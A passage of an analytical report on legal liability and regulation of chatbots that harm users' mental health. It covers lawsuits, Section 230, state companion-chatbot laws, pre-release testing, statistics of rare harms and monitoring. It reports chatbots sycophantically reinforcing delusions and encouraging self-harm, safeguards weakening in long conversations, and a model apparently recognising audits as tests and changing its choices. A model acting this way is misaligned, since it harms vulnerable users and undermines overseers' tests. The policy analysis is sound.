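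Two of the vendors' defences are also in tension. A vendor that claims the replies express its own choices will find it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen them. But arguing that nobody chose the words raises Barrett's doubt about whether they are anyone's expression. Users' right to receive information may be the vendors' better argument because it largely avoids this problem.

### Section 230

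Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 US law, generally prevents people from suing an online service for publishing information "provided by another information content provider", such as a user's post. The National Law Review predicts that AI companies will use this defence, which has often protected social media companies.

A vendor could argue that its model learned from text other people wrote and that the user's messages shaped each reply. Claimants can respond that the model composed new sentences, so the vendor at least helped create them. They can also focus on design choices, such as memory or the lack of age checks, as claimants against social media companies increasingly do.

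The defence looks weak for an ordinary ChatGPT conversation, because no other person wrote the reply. It is stronger when a chatbot reproduces a web page word for word. Character.AI falls between these cases, because its users can create characters for others to talk to by writing a name and description. Garcia alleged that even these characters depend mainly on the company's programming and training data. If a court accepted that, the user who wrote the description would be responsible for only a small part of what the character said.

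### The suits by state attorneys general

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that these eight states coordinated their lawsuits and used the same lawyers, and that their complaints share long identical passages. But each state filed in its own courts, so the judges could reach different conclusions.

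Levy reports that the eight states accuse OpenAI of breaking consumer protection laws by harming children and deceiving adults. Iowa alleges that ChatGPT encourages paranoia and gives dangerous medical advice. Arizona alleges that it sometimes discourages teenagers from sharing personal information with their parents. OpenAI responds that ChatGPT has protections for teenagers, who use it for less than 15 minutes a day on average. OpenAI also says it wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry rather than for one company.

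Deception claims depend less on whether the vendor could foresee a particular injury. Suppose a vendor advertises that its chatbot responds safely to people in crisis, but its own tests show that it fails in three out of ten long conversations. A state could argue that the advertisement was misleading without identifying anyone who was hurt or explaining how the chatbot affected them. Private claimants usually have to prove more. The Florida law that Garcia used requires them to show that the deception caused them actual damage.

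Disclosing a risk can strengthen claims that depend on foreseeability but weaken claims of deception. When OpenAI announced in August 2025 that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations, it made later injuries easier to foresee but gave itself a better defence against claims that it hid the problem. A vendor could also avoid some deception claims by promising less, without making its chatbot safer. States can challenge more practices if they prove unfairness instead of deception, but they would then likely need evidence of harm, and disputes about foreseeability and causation may return.

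### How the parties contest causation

Causation may be the hardest part of the families' cases. They must show that the particular defect or careless act they allege caused the harm, not just that a chatbot was involved. If they allege a lack of age checks, they must show that a check would probably have kept the child away from the chatbot or given the child a safer version. This theory does not help families of adults. If they allege sycophancy, they must show that a less agreeable chatbot would probably have made a difference.

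Under Florida law, a failure-to-warn claim fails if the person did not read the warnings provided or already knew of the danger. The *Garcia* defendants objected that Garcia had not alleged that she usually read software warnings or monitored her son's use of technology. Judge Conway ruled that it was enough for Garcia to allege that she would have stopped Sewell from using the app if she had known its dangers. At trial, a jury would have had to decide whether to believe this.

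Both sides could have used the therapist's diagnosis. Character Technologies could have said that Sewell had a mood disorder and that a professional blamed something other than the app. Garcia could have answered that the disorder appeared after he started using the app, and that the therapist did not know he was using it. Coordinating the California cases will not remove such disputes. A ruling on ChatGPT's design could apply to all 33 lawsuits, but the evidence about each user's life would still differ.

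Language models' unpredictability also complicates the evidence. The National Law Review quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote in 2025 that developers do not know precisely why a model chooses certain words. Claimants may therefore struggle to trace a reply to a particular design decision. Their experts could instead run the recorded conversation many times through versions of the model with and without the alleged fault, much as Moore and colleagues did with newer models. If 40% of the faulty version's replies endorsed the user's despair, compared with 5% of the corrected version's, a jury could reasonably conclude that the fault probably caused the reply. The family would still have to persuade the jury that a better reply would have prevented the death.

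## What duties do existing laws impose?

Courts are still deciding preliminary questions, but legislatures have begun to write duties into law. Twelve US states had passed laws on companion chatbots by September 2026, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). Nine of these laws don't take effect until 2027, so few of the duties apply yet.

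Legislators have three main ways to deal with harms that are hard to predict. They can name a harm in the statute, so that vendors cannot argue that nobody foresaw it. They can ban chatbots that could foreseeably cause harm. Or they can require vendors to look for harms and record what they find. Some laws combine these approaches.

### Laws that name the harm

Since January 2026, California's SB 243 (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025) has prohibited a vendor from letting a companion chatbot talk to users unless the vendor maintains a protocol for preventing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the vendor must publish the protocol's details. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the vendor must also tell users that it is artificial. These duties protect adults as well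 as children.

The statute requires vendors to maintain a protocol for preventing dangerous replies, rather than to achieve a particular result. A vendor whose chatbot gave such a reply could argue that it had complied by maintaining a protocol. The wording also leaves room for the user's family to answer that a protocol that stops working in long conversations is not one for preventing dangerous replies.

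From July 2027, vendors must also report each year how many crisis referrals their chatbots made. That figure will be hard to interpret because it would rise if more users were in distress or if the software got better at detecting distress, and it leaves out users whose distress the software didn't detect.

Other states have widened the protocol. The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) requires it to cover imminent physical violence as well. The vendor must use "evidence-based methods" to detect users at risk, and if a user shows signs of danger again after a first referral, the next referral must follow clinical best practice. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* notes that the law defines neither standard. The duty covers only messages "clearly indicating" a risk, so it may not help a user whose despair shows only across many messages.

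New York's new law names far more. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. The text, the New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026), bans twelve categories of chatbot feature for minors. Eleven of them fall into four groups:

- **Seeming human or close to the user:** suggesting that the chatbot is alive or has emotions, claiming a relationship with the user, offering personal opinions or emotional appeals, asking unprompted about feelings, and deceiving minors about what it is.
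- **Pleasing the user:** flattery or sycophancy, and pursuing engagement at the expense of safety guardrails.
- **Remembering the user:** drawing on health or personal information that the user gave more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session.
- **Encouraging harm:** promoting suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug abuse, encouraging secrecy or isolation, and producing sexual content.

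The twelfth category covers any other feature that simulates companionship or deceives minors, if the state's attorney general identifies it by regulation. The main weakness of naming harms in advance is that legislators can name only the harms they already know about. This category partly makes up for that, because the attorney general could add a newly discovered kind of false intimacy without another statute.

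These bans apply whether or not the vendor could foresee the harm, and having taken reasonable measures is no defence. This is severe for sycophancy, which no vendor has eliminated. The law bans "design features" that generate sycophantic replies, so a vendor could argue that an occasional flattering sentence is not a feature. But the ban applies if a feature generates such replies "at any point" in an interaction. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told LaCasse that it is unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins.

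The 12-hour limit on memory could make some conversations more dangerous. Suppose a 15-year-old tells a chatbot on Monday that they have thought about suicide, and on Tuesday asks for help writing goodbye messages to friends. Monday's message changes what Tuesday's request probably means, but the New York law seems to forbid the chatbot from using it. For minors, the law may also rule out some of the safety summaries that OpenAI credits with improving ChatGPT's replies about suicide. California's newer law avoids this problem because its definition of memory excludes information needed for a child's safety.

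### Laws that make foreseeability the trigger

California's AB 1064, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in October 2025, would have prohibited vendors from offering children a companion chatbot unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of certain behaviours. According to the California Assembly's *Governor's Veto* (2025), these included encouraging self-harm or violence, discouraging a child from seeking help, and excessive sycophancy, which the bill described as putting validation of the user's beliefs ahead of accuracy or the child's safety.

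Foreseeability normally limits defendants' liability, but under AB 1064 it would have counted against them. Suppose a chatbot encourages self-harm in one of every 10 million replies, and children receive 50 million replies a day. The vendor can foresee about five such replies daily. In a negligence case, it might have a good defence if it had taken every reasonable precaution. Under AB 1064, the vendor could not have lawfully offered the chatbot to children, because those five replies would show that it was capable of encouraging self-harm.

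Industry groups led by the Computer & Communications Industry Association similarly objected that a chatbot's tips on healthy eating might help most people but encourage someone with an eating disorder. The disorder would not be apparent unless the user mentioned it. Newsom thought the bill might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on children using these products. The bill set no threshold for "foreseeably capable," so a vendor would have had to guess at one, though supporters could have argued that courts would read the phrase to exclude very remote possibilities.

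Connecticut came close to adopting the same test. In April 2026, a bill before the Connecticut General Assembly (2026) would have barred vendors from offering an AI companion to a minor if it was "reasonably foreseeable" that the companion was capable of any of the behaviours the bill listed. One was putting validation of the user's beliefs ahead of accuracy or safety, which the bill described in almost the same words as AB 1064. Users and their parents could have sued for punitive damages.

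Connecticut's bill became law in May without any of this. A vendor may now offer a companion to minors if it has measures in place that "meet or exceed industry standards" to prevent the listed behaviours. Only the attorney general can enforce the law. Tobey and colleagues still describe the foreseeability test as part of Connecticut's law, but the enacted text does not contain it. They report no such test in the other eleven states, so apparently no state now bans a chatbot merely because it could foreseeably cause harm.

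The industry standard is easier for vendors to meet, and perhaps too easy. If every vendor tested only short conversations, doing the same might be enough to comply, although a court in a negligence case could still find the whole industry careless. The standard could also rise, because some models already resist delusions much better than others, and a regulator could argue that their vendors have set the standard for everyone else.

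Connecticut's legislators also narrowed the rule on sycophancy. The enacted law covers excessive praise only when it is part of a manipulative technique "intended to extend interaction" with the chatbot. Training on users' approval can produce flattery that nobody intended, and a vendor could argue that the law does not cover that flattery.

New Hampshire requires even more of claimants. Providers there may be liable if their systems "knowingly facilitate, encourage, or recommend" self-harm, violence or certain other conduct to a child, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Enacted AI Legislation Chart* (2026). Affected individuals can sue, but it is unclear what it means for software to do something knowingly. If claimants have to show that the company actually knew, showing that it should have known would not be enough.

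### Laws that require vendors to look for harm

Newsom had promised to work on a replacement for AB 1064, and on 10 September 2026 he signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law. Most of its duties start in July 2027. The text, available as GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires a vendor that allows children to use its companion chatbot to take these steps:

1. Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, assess the risks to children and document the results and methods. A vendor that relied only on public benchmarks must explain why.
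2. Take reasonable measures to reduce the risks it has found, and document them.
3. Have an independent auditor check its compliance by January 2029 and every two years after that. It also needs an audit before releasing a modification that its own assessment shows would increase the risk to children.
4. Send a summary of each audit to the attorney general and publish a shorter one.

Vendors with annual revenue below $500 million do not need audits until 2032, which could exempt many smaller companion apps.

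These duties require a vendor to investigate, so it cannot comply by pointing out that it had never heard of a problem. But under the definitions, it only has to reduce "reasonably foreseeable" risks, and psychological harm counts only if it is severe and would foreseeably happen to "a reasonable child". A vendor might therefore leave out a danger that affects only children with a rare vulnerability, such as an early stage of psychosis. The test is also somewhat circular, because what a vendor can foresee depends partly on how thoroughly it investigates.

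Another weak point is the requirement to summarise the results of "any evaluation" of each covered harm, which a vendor might read as a duty to report only the tests it happened to run. The law probably requires a test for every covered harm, since it also requires vendors to describe their methods for evaluating these harms.

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 would probably have counted as a substantial modification because it materially changed how ChatGPT behaved. OpenAI would therefore have had to assess the risk to children before releasing it. On the lenient reading, the company could have reported good results from its usual tests, none of which measured sycophancy. The assessment would then have shown no increased risk, so OpenAI would not have needed an audit before the release.

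Besides assessments, Adam's Law requires vendors to take reasonable measures to stop their chatbots from doing certain things with children, including encouraging self-harm, claiming to be conscious, expressing romantic interest, encouraging emotional reliance, and flattering the child excessively. By default, a child can chat for at most one hour at a time and two hours a day, and the chatbot does not carry memories from one conversation into another. Only a parent can change these settings. The memory rule has a partial exception for users aged 16 and over, but only if the vendor has effective guardrails against the "degradation" of its safety measures. The California law thus addresses a problem that OpenAI publicly described in August 2025.

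The time limits may not survive a legal challenge. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, a court recently blocked a Virginia rule comparable to Connecticut's new one-hour default limit on algorithmic social media feeds for minors. California's chatbot limits are similar enough that vendors could try the same argument.

SB 1119 also seems to leave a gap in its timetable. It repeals SB 243's special rules for minors, such as a reminder every three hours to take a break. The repeal takes effect in January 2027, but most of the replacement duties don't start until July. For those six months, children in California may have fewer specific protections than they had in 2026, though the suicide protocol stays in force.

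### Who is protected, and who can sue

| Law | Role of foreseeability | Whom it protects | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | None, as it names suicide and self-harm | All users | Anyone injured by a violation, for at least $1,000 per violation |
| New York S9051B | None, as it names 12 categories of feature | Minors, and adults whose age the vendor has not checked | Attorney general, for up to $25,000 per violation |
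| Connecticut bill, April 2026 | Banned a companion if listed harms were foreseeable | Minors | Attorney general, users and parents |
| Connecticut law as enacted | None, as it names harms and refers to industry standards | All users for crisis protocols, minors for most other duties | Attorney general |
| New Hampshire HB 143 | Requires knowledge instead | Children | Affected individuals |
| California SB 1119 | Defines the risks that vendors must reduce | Children, and adults if the vendor does not check ages | Public prosecutors, and children who are harmed |

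Under Adam's Law, prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one. A negligent release that affected 100,000 children could therefore bring a penalty of up to $500 million, even if few of them were hurt.

A child who is harmed can sue under Adam's Law over missing safeguards, such as an inadequate crisis protocol or a failure to take reasonable measures against flattery. Emotional harm must amount to serious distress. The child cannot sue under this law merely because the vendor skipped its risk assessment or audit. But both California laws preserve duties under other law, so a family could still argue in a negligence case that a careful vendor would have done the assessment. For the same reason, a vendor that complies with both statutes can still be negligent. Washington and Oregon also allow private lawsuits, and Oregon's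 statute sets minimum damages, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*.

Injured families may have trouble learning what auditors found. The audit reports that California's attorney general obtains are confidential, and the public gets only a high-level summary. By contrast, South Carolina's law on online services for children requires annual independent audits that the public can read (Inside Privacy, *State and Federal Developments in Minors' Privacy in 2026*, 2026).

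How a law defines a companion chatbot can matter as much as the duties it imposes. California's definition covers a system that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, whatever its vendor designed it for. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, therefore expect it to cover some general assistants. This matters because the 33 coordinated lawsuits in San Francisco concern ChatGPT, not an app sold as a friend. Connecticut's law excludes a company that supplies a model to another business, to the extent that the supplier does not alone decide how people will use the model. A supplier in the position Garcia alleged Google was in might therefore have no duties under that law. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) reports that technology companies are trying to write state safety rules that exempt some of their key products.

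None of these laws does much for adults. All twelve state laws that Tobey and colleagues compared require vendors to disclose that the chatbot is an AI and to respond to suicidal users, but most of the other duties cover only minors. The disclosure is unlikely to do much against delusions or dependence, because people have confided in programs they knew were programs ever since ELIZA. *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026), compiled before Hochul signed New York's bill, marks only one enacted state law, Washington's, as dealing with sycophancy.

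Some adults may incidentally gain protections meant for children. In California, a vendor must either determine users' ages or give everyone most of these protections. In New York, a vendor must check that a user is an adult before offering any of the features banned for children. Adults who prove their age therefore lose protections. Vendors will have a commercial reason to check, because the children's version of a chatbot remembers less and limits how long people can use it. Age checks also reduce users' privacy.

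### Federal law and attempts to override the states

Congress has also concentrated on children. By the end of August 2026, the House had passed the KIDS Act, which provides for a reminder every three hours that a chatbot is not human, according to Gluck and Fryc. Senate committees had approved the CHATBOT Act and the Youth AI Privacy Act. The GUARD Act, which would ban under-18s from using AI companions, passed the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously in April, according to Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026). None of the four bills had become law. They also have opponents outside the industry. *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* (Mullin, 2026) criticises that bill on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group.

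The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act without a new statute. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots for harm to children. It can also sue over unfair practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. This test covers adults as well as children, is not limited to particular harms, and does not require proof that the company foresaw the injury. But the FTC would need evidence that a chatbot's behaviour was likely to cause substantial injury, and that evidence is still limited for delusions in previously healthy people.

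President Donald Trump warned states in December 2025 not to regulate AI, but six months later they were increasingly doing so, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging* (2026). His warning does not repeal state laws, though Congress could override them by statute. The administration has asked Congress not to override state laws that protect children from harmful chatbots, according to MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026). If Congress kept those laws but overrode other state rules on AI, the few laws that protect adults would be most at risk.

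### Rules in other countries

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, protects adults more, at least as written. It bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions, if this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm, which can be psychological. Fines can reach 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. A related ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation.

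It is doubtful that either ban covers ordinary sycophancy. A vendor could argue that it did not aim to manipulate anyone and that the model learned to agree with people as a side effect of training. The recitals also suggest that regulators should not presume an intention to distort behaviour when the distortion results from an outside factor that the provider could not reasonably foresee or control. A user's undisclosed illness might be such a factor, but that defence would be weaker if the user had described the symptoms to the chatbot for weeks.

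The AI Act also requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, report serious incidents, and reduce "systemic risks", which can include reasonably foreseeable effects on public health. A regulator could argue that a model that reinforces delusions among a small share of several hundred million users poses such a risk. These duties fall on the company that develops the model, which may not be the one that offers the chatbot. The new Product Liability Directive separately covers compensation for injured users.

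Of all these rules, the ones that China's internet regulator drafted in December 2025 for human-like AI services come closest to a duty to protect adults from emotional dependence. Providers would have to monitor users of any age closely for signs of extreme emotion and dependence, and step in when they found them. A person would take over if a user spoke explicitly of suicide, and users would get a reminder after two hours of continuous chat.

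Britain's Online Safety Act 2023, as originally passed, was poorly suited to chatbots because it mainly concerns search engines and content that users share with one another. A private conversation between one person and a chatbot can fall outside both categories. In Australia, industry codes that the online safety regulator registered in September 2025 require companion chatbots to keep sexual and self-harm material away from children, but the codes do little to protect adults who have delusions.

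### A deluded adult under these laws

The case of the user who came to believe that the neighbours were spying on them can show the gaps in existing laws. Suppose the user is 40, the vendor has confirmed their age, and all the state laws are in force.

For the first few weeks, the user asks for practical help, such as a table for logging when the neighbours' lights go on. The chatbot's replies reinforce the user's belief without mentioning suicide or violence. In New York, the user would see a notice every three hours that the chatbot is not human, which they already know. California's suicide protocol would not be triggered. The risk assessment under Adam's Law covers only children, and Connecticut's clause on excessive praise protects only minors, so neither would help this user.

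If the user then writes that they are going next door tonight to attack the neighbours, Connecticut's protocol applies because the message clearly indicates imminent violence. The vendor must have measures to stop the chatbot from encouraging the attack, and the chatbot must refer the user to mental health services. California's SB 243 would require no response because its protocol covers only suicide and self-harm.

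If the user instead writes that they want to die, all twelve state laws require the vendor to refer them to crisis services. In California, the user could also sue if they were injured because the vendor had no protocol. By the time they write this, though, the user may have spent weeks in the delusion, lost their job and stopped speaking to their sister.

If the vendor has never checked the user's age, however, New York's ban on sycophancy would apply from the first message. In California, the vendor would also have to turn memory off, end each session after an hour, and take reasonable measures against excessive flattery. These rules might have interrupted the weeks of reinforcement, although a chatbot can help someone log the neighbours' lights without flattering them. If the vendor broke the rules, New York's attorney general could seek damages, but the user could not sue under either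 provision, because New York allows no private claim and California allows one only for children.

In Europe, a regulator could investigate whether the chatbot had manipulated the user or whether the model's developer had neglected a systemic risk. In the United States, the FTC or a state attorney general could challenge the design as unfair. These authorities would not have to prove that the vendor could have foreseen this user's delusion, but they are not obliged to take up the case. An American user seeking compensation for what happened in the weeks before any message about violence or suicide would mostly have to rely on negligence and product liability, where the vendor can still dispute what it could have foreseen.

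## Which duties suit a product whose failures are not well understood?

Legislators can avoid much of the dispute over what a vendor could have foreseen by their choice between two kinds of duty. An outcome duty requires a vendor to prevent a specified harm or behaviour, as New York's ban on sycophancy towards minors does. A process duty requires a vendor to take specified steps, such as testing, monitoring or reporting, whatever the outcome.

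A vendor may be excused for failing to prevent a harm it did not foresee, but that does not excuse it from looking for the harm. If a vendor skips a legally required test, it has broken the law even if it never suspected that its memory feature could reinforce delusions. If it runs the test and finds the problem, it would struggle to argue that later injuries were unforeseeable.

Outcome duties work best where vendors can already control the behaviour. In tests by Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 99.3% of single messages involving a possible risk of suicide or self-harm, and to all of them with the standing instructions from the company's own app. A law could reasonably forbid the few failures that remain. The same model behaved appropriately throughout 94% of longer conversations with those instructions and 60% without them. Since no vendor knows how to eliminate these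 failures, a duty to measure and reduce them is more realistic than a ban.

### Testing long conversations before release

Vendors no longer learn much from single-message tests. Anthropic found that all three models in its Claude 4.5 series responded appropriately to more than 98% of clearly risky requests. A vendor can test longer conversations by having one language model play a vulnerable user and another score the chatbot's replies.

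*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* describes a system of this kind, SIM-VAIL. Psychiatrists wrote 30 user profiles by combining five vulnerabilities, such as mania or depression, with six aims, such as seeking permission for something risky. The researchers ran each profile three times against nine chatbots. The chatbots' behaviour became more concerning as the conversations went on, most quickly with simulated users who were manic or psychotic. Such a test can catch a chatbot that behaves well at first but gets worse during a conversation.

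The automated scores correlated with individual clinicians' ratings at 0.49, slightly higher than the correlation among the clinicians' own ratings (0.41). Exceeding the clinicians' agreement with one another is a low standard because they often disagree about such replies.

SIM-VAIL's conversations also lasted at most ten exchanges, and many reported delusions took far longer to develop. The simulated users were trying to provoke failures, so the results cannot show how often real users encounter them. A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, by the blogger cheema (2026), Claude Mythos 5.2's internal activity in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts suggested that it had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. These audits were not specifically about mental health,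 and cheema complains that Anthropic barely estimated how much this changed the model's behaviour.

Replays of real conversations are harder for models to recognise as tests. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company takes recent chats from users who allow this, removes identifying details, deletes the old model's last reply and has the new model write another. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of these replays as tests, a similar share to real traffic, compared with nearly 100% of traditional tests.

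Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compared replay-based forecasts with what happened after release. When the frequency of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replays predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual tests, which use difficult prompts, predicted it in 7. However, one replay forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

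A replay tests only one reply at a time. If the new model would gradually have done the user more harm, the replay won't show it, because the old model wrote all the earlier replies. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found no meaningful benefit from simulating more turns, but the kinds of misbehaviour it gives as examples, such as lying about tools, do not build up over weeks as delusions can.

### How large a test must be

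Suppose that a harm affects a fraction p of users, and that a vendor tries its chatbot on n randomly chosen people. The chance that all of them escape harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate of harm that is still plausible after a test with no cases, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It means a harm affecting one user in 10,000 has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a test of about 30,000 people. The table applies the rule to a chatbot with 500 million weekly users, the number OpenAI reported for ChatGPT in April 2025.

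| People tested, with no cases of harm | Highest plausible rate | People harmed at that rate, among 500 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 333 | 1.5 million |
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,333 | 150,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 50,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in 333,333 | 1,500 |

These figures assume that the vendor notices every case. If it notices only half of them, it needs to test twice as many people.

The vendor also has to work out whether the chatbot caused the cases it sees. Suppose two users in every 10,000 would have a manic or psychotic episode in a given month anyway, and a new model causes one more. Among 30,000 users, the vendor would expect nine cases instead of six, a difference that could easily be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting the increase by the usual statistical standard, the vendor would need about 390,000 users on the new model and as many on the old one. Few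 clinical trials are that large, but the two groups together would be less than 0.2% of 500 million users.

When a product's failures are not well understood, there is a strong argument for staged release, in which a vendor first gives a new version to a small random group of users and expands the release only if signs of crisis are no more common in that group than among other users. The comparison fails if the vendor measures the wrong thing, as OpenAI did in April 2025 when it looked at whether users liked an update. It can also miss harm that takes longer than the trial to develop. After that update, OpenAI planned to let users volunteer to test some models early, in an "alpha" phase. But volunteers are a poor substitute for a random group, because people keen to try new software may differ from those most at risk.

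Replays can also miss rare failures. OpenAI's method cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. OpenAI has estimated that one message in 10,000 shows possible signs of psychosis or mania, so a model that mishandled 5% of those messages would be at that limit. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. The vendor could replay more of the conversations that show signs of crisis, but these would include only the kinds of crisis it already knew how to detect.

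### Monitoring and incident reports

Some harms will become apparent only after release. *Technological folie à deux* (2025) argues that companies should monitor for these harms whether or not a model is intended for clinical use. A vendor can do this by tracking harmful replies and signs of crisis for each version of its chatbot and investigating any change. This can reveal problems that depend on stored memory or months of use. But chat logs end when the user stops typing, so the vendor may not be able to tell a user who has been hospitalized from one who has lost interest.

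Relatives and doctors can supply the missing information. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyses 185 reports that a support group, the Human Line Project, collected through a web form over about six months. Ninety were second-hand accounts from people such as relatives and friends. Many of the 185 reports described serious social, occupational or clinical consequences. Like the chat logs from harmed users, these self-selected reports cannot show how common such harm is.

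*An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) suggests adapting Britain's Yellow Card scheme, through which doctors and patients report suspected drug reactions, and notes that regulators could make this kind of surveillance mandatory. The duty would need a low threshold, because vendors usually dispute causation and might report almost nothing if they had to report only the injuries their chatbots had caused. American drug companies must report serious, unexpected reactions within 15 days, even if they doubt that the drug was the cause, and a report does not count as an admission.

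### The comparison with drug safety

Most drugs go on sale after trials in a few thousand people, so rare reactions often become known only after many more people have taken them. Britain set up the Yellow Card scheme in 1964, after thalidomide caused severe birth defects.

Even with such systems, regulators can take years to recognise a harm. Merck began selling the painkiller Vioxx in the United States in 1999. A trial published the next year found heart attacks in 0.4% of patients taking Vioxx and 0.1% of those taking an older painkiller, but Merck argued that the older drug might protect the heart. The company withdrew Vioxx only in 2004, after a placebo-controlled trial found that the drug roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Tens of millions of people had taken it by then.

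Heart attacks are common, so doctors had little reason to suspect a painkiller when a patient had one. Incident reports work better for unusual harms that people readily connect with the product, such as a delusion about the chatbot itself. A vendor needs a comparison group to find out whether a chatbot increases depression or suicide attempts, because both are common among people who don't use it.

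The analogy has limits. Vioxx stayed chemically the same throughout its time on the market, whereas OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, so evidence about one version soon becomes outdated. Chatbots also have no fixed dose, since two people who each chat for an hour may get completely different replies. A doctor usually knows which drugs a patient has been prescribed, but the patient's conversations with a chatbot are private.

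Drugs also need approval before they go on sale. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration had not approved any AI chatbot to diagnose or treat a mental disorder as of May 2026. Yet in an October 2025 survey, 35% of US adults aged 18 to 49 said they used AI tools for mental health support at least weekly.

In one way, chatbots are easier to monitor than drugs. Drug companies rarely know who took their tablets or when, whereas a chatbot vendor can record every reply and when the user received it.

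### Outside auditors and researchers

An auditor can check whether a vendor ran the required tests, but it will learn more by rerunning some of them. It should use new scenarios, so that the vendor cannot train its model to pass, and test the product people use, with its memory and standing instructions. An outsider who could test only Claude Fable 5.1 without Anthropic's app would have recorded appropriate behaviour in 60% of the conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 94% in the app. For another chatbot, testing without memory might make the product look safer than it is. Auditors may also be reluctant to criticise companies that hire them. A regulator could reduce this problem by choosing the auditor and charging the vendor.

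Independent researchers can look for problems that nobody thought to include in an audit. OpenAI acknowledges that the most informative evidence is often available only to the labs, because real conversations are private, but outsiders can still learn something useful from public ones. When OpenAI tried its replay method on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, the forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on its own recent data.

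Delusions are harder to study from published data. Moore and colleagues published the short passages they used in *DelusionEval* but not the longer histories, in which safeguards weakened, because they could not reliably remove identifying details. A law could instead require vendors to let approved researchers analyse conversations on the vendors' computers and take away only the overall results. A regulator or university panel would have to approve the researchers, since vendors might favour sympathetic ones.

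### Correcting or withdrawing a model

Testing and monitoring protect users only if the vendor acts on the results. A vendor can correct a chatbot much faster than a drug company can recall a drug. OpenAI, for example, rolled back GPT-4o in one day.

A correction can also help within a conversation. In the SIM-VAIL study, replacing a chatbot's first seriously concerning reply with a safer one made its later replies less concerning for at least five exchanges, though only by about 0.4 points on a ten-point scale.

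A quick fix may correct only part of a problem. Before releasing Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic found that the underlying model handled some conversations about self-harm worse than an earlier model had. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that new standing instructions for the app greatly improved the overall results but did less to stop the model from describing self-harm as an effective way to cope. Anthropic concluded that it might have to address this in training. The law should therefore require vendors to repeat their tests after a correction. A vendor that restores an older version instead should have evidence that the older version is safer.

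### What vendors already do

Vendors already take many of these steps voluntarily. In October 2025, OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests for future models. Clinicians reviewed more than 1,800 replies for the company and found that an updated GPT-5 gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies than GPT-4o.

OpenAI has since trained ChatGPT to pay more attention to warning signs that accumulate. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports a 50% improvement in safe replies in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and 16% in those about harming others. The first figure is hard to interpret without a starting rate, because it could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports further gains in conversations where no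 single message reveals the danger.

The wide margins of error in Anthropic's results for longer conversations suggest that it tested each model on only about 50 conversations about suicide and self-harm. Claude Fable 5 scored 100% in one round with the app's instructions. If that round had 50 conversations, then by the rule of three, the model could still fail in up to 6% of such conversations.

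Together, these results are good evidence that safeguards reduce harmful replies in tests. Outside researchers have also found large improvements between some models, but vendors designed most of the tests of specific safeguards. None of the results shows that fewer users became ill. A legal duty would probably make the most difference to vendors that publish no results.

### Box-ticking and the incentive not to know

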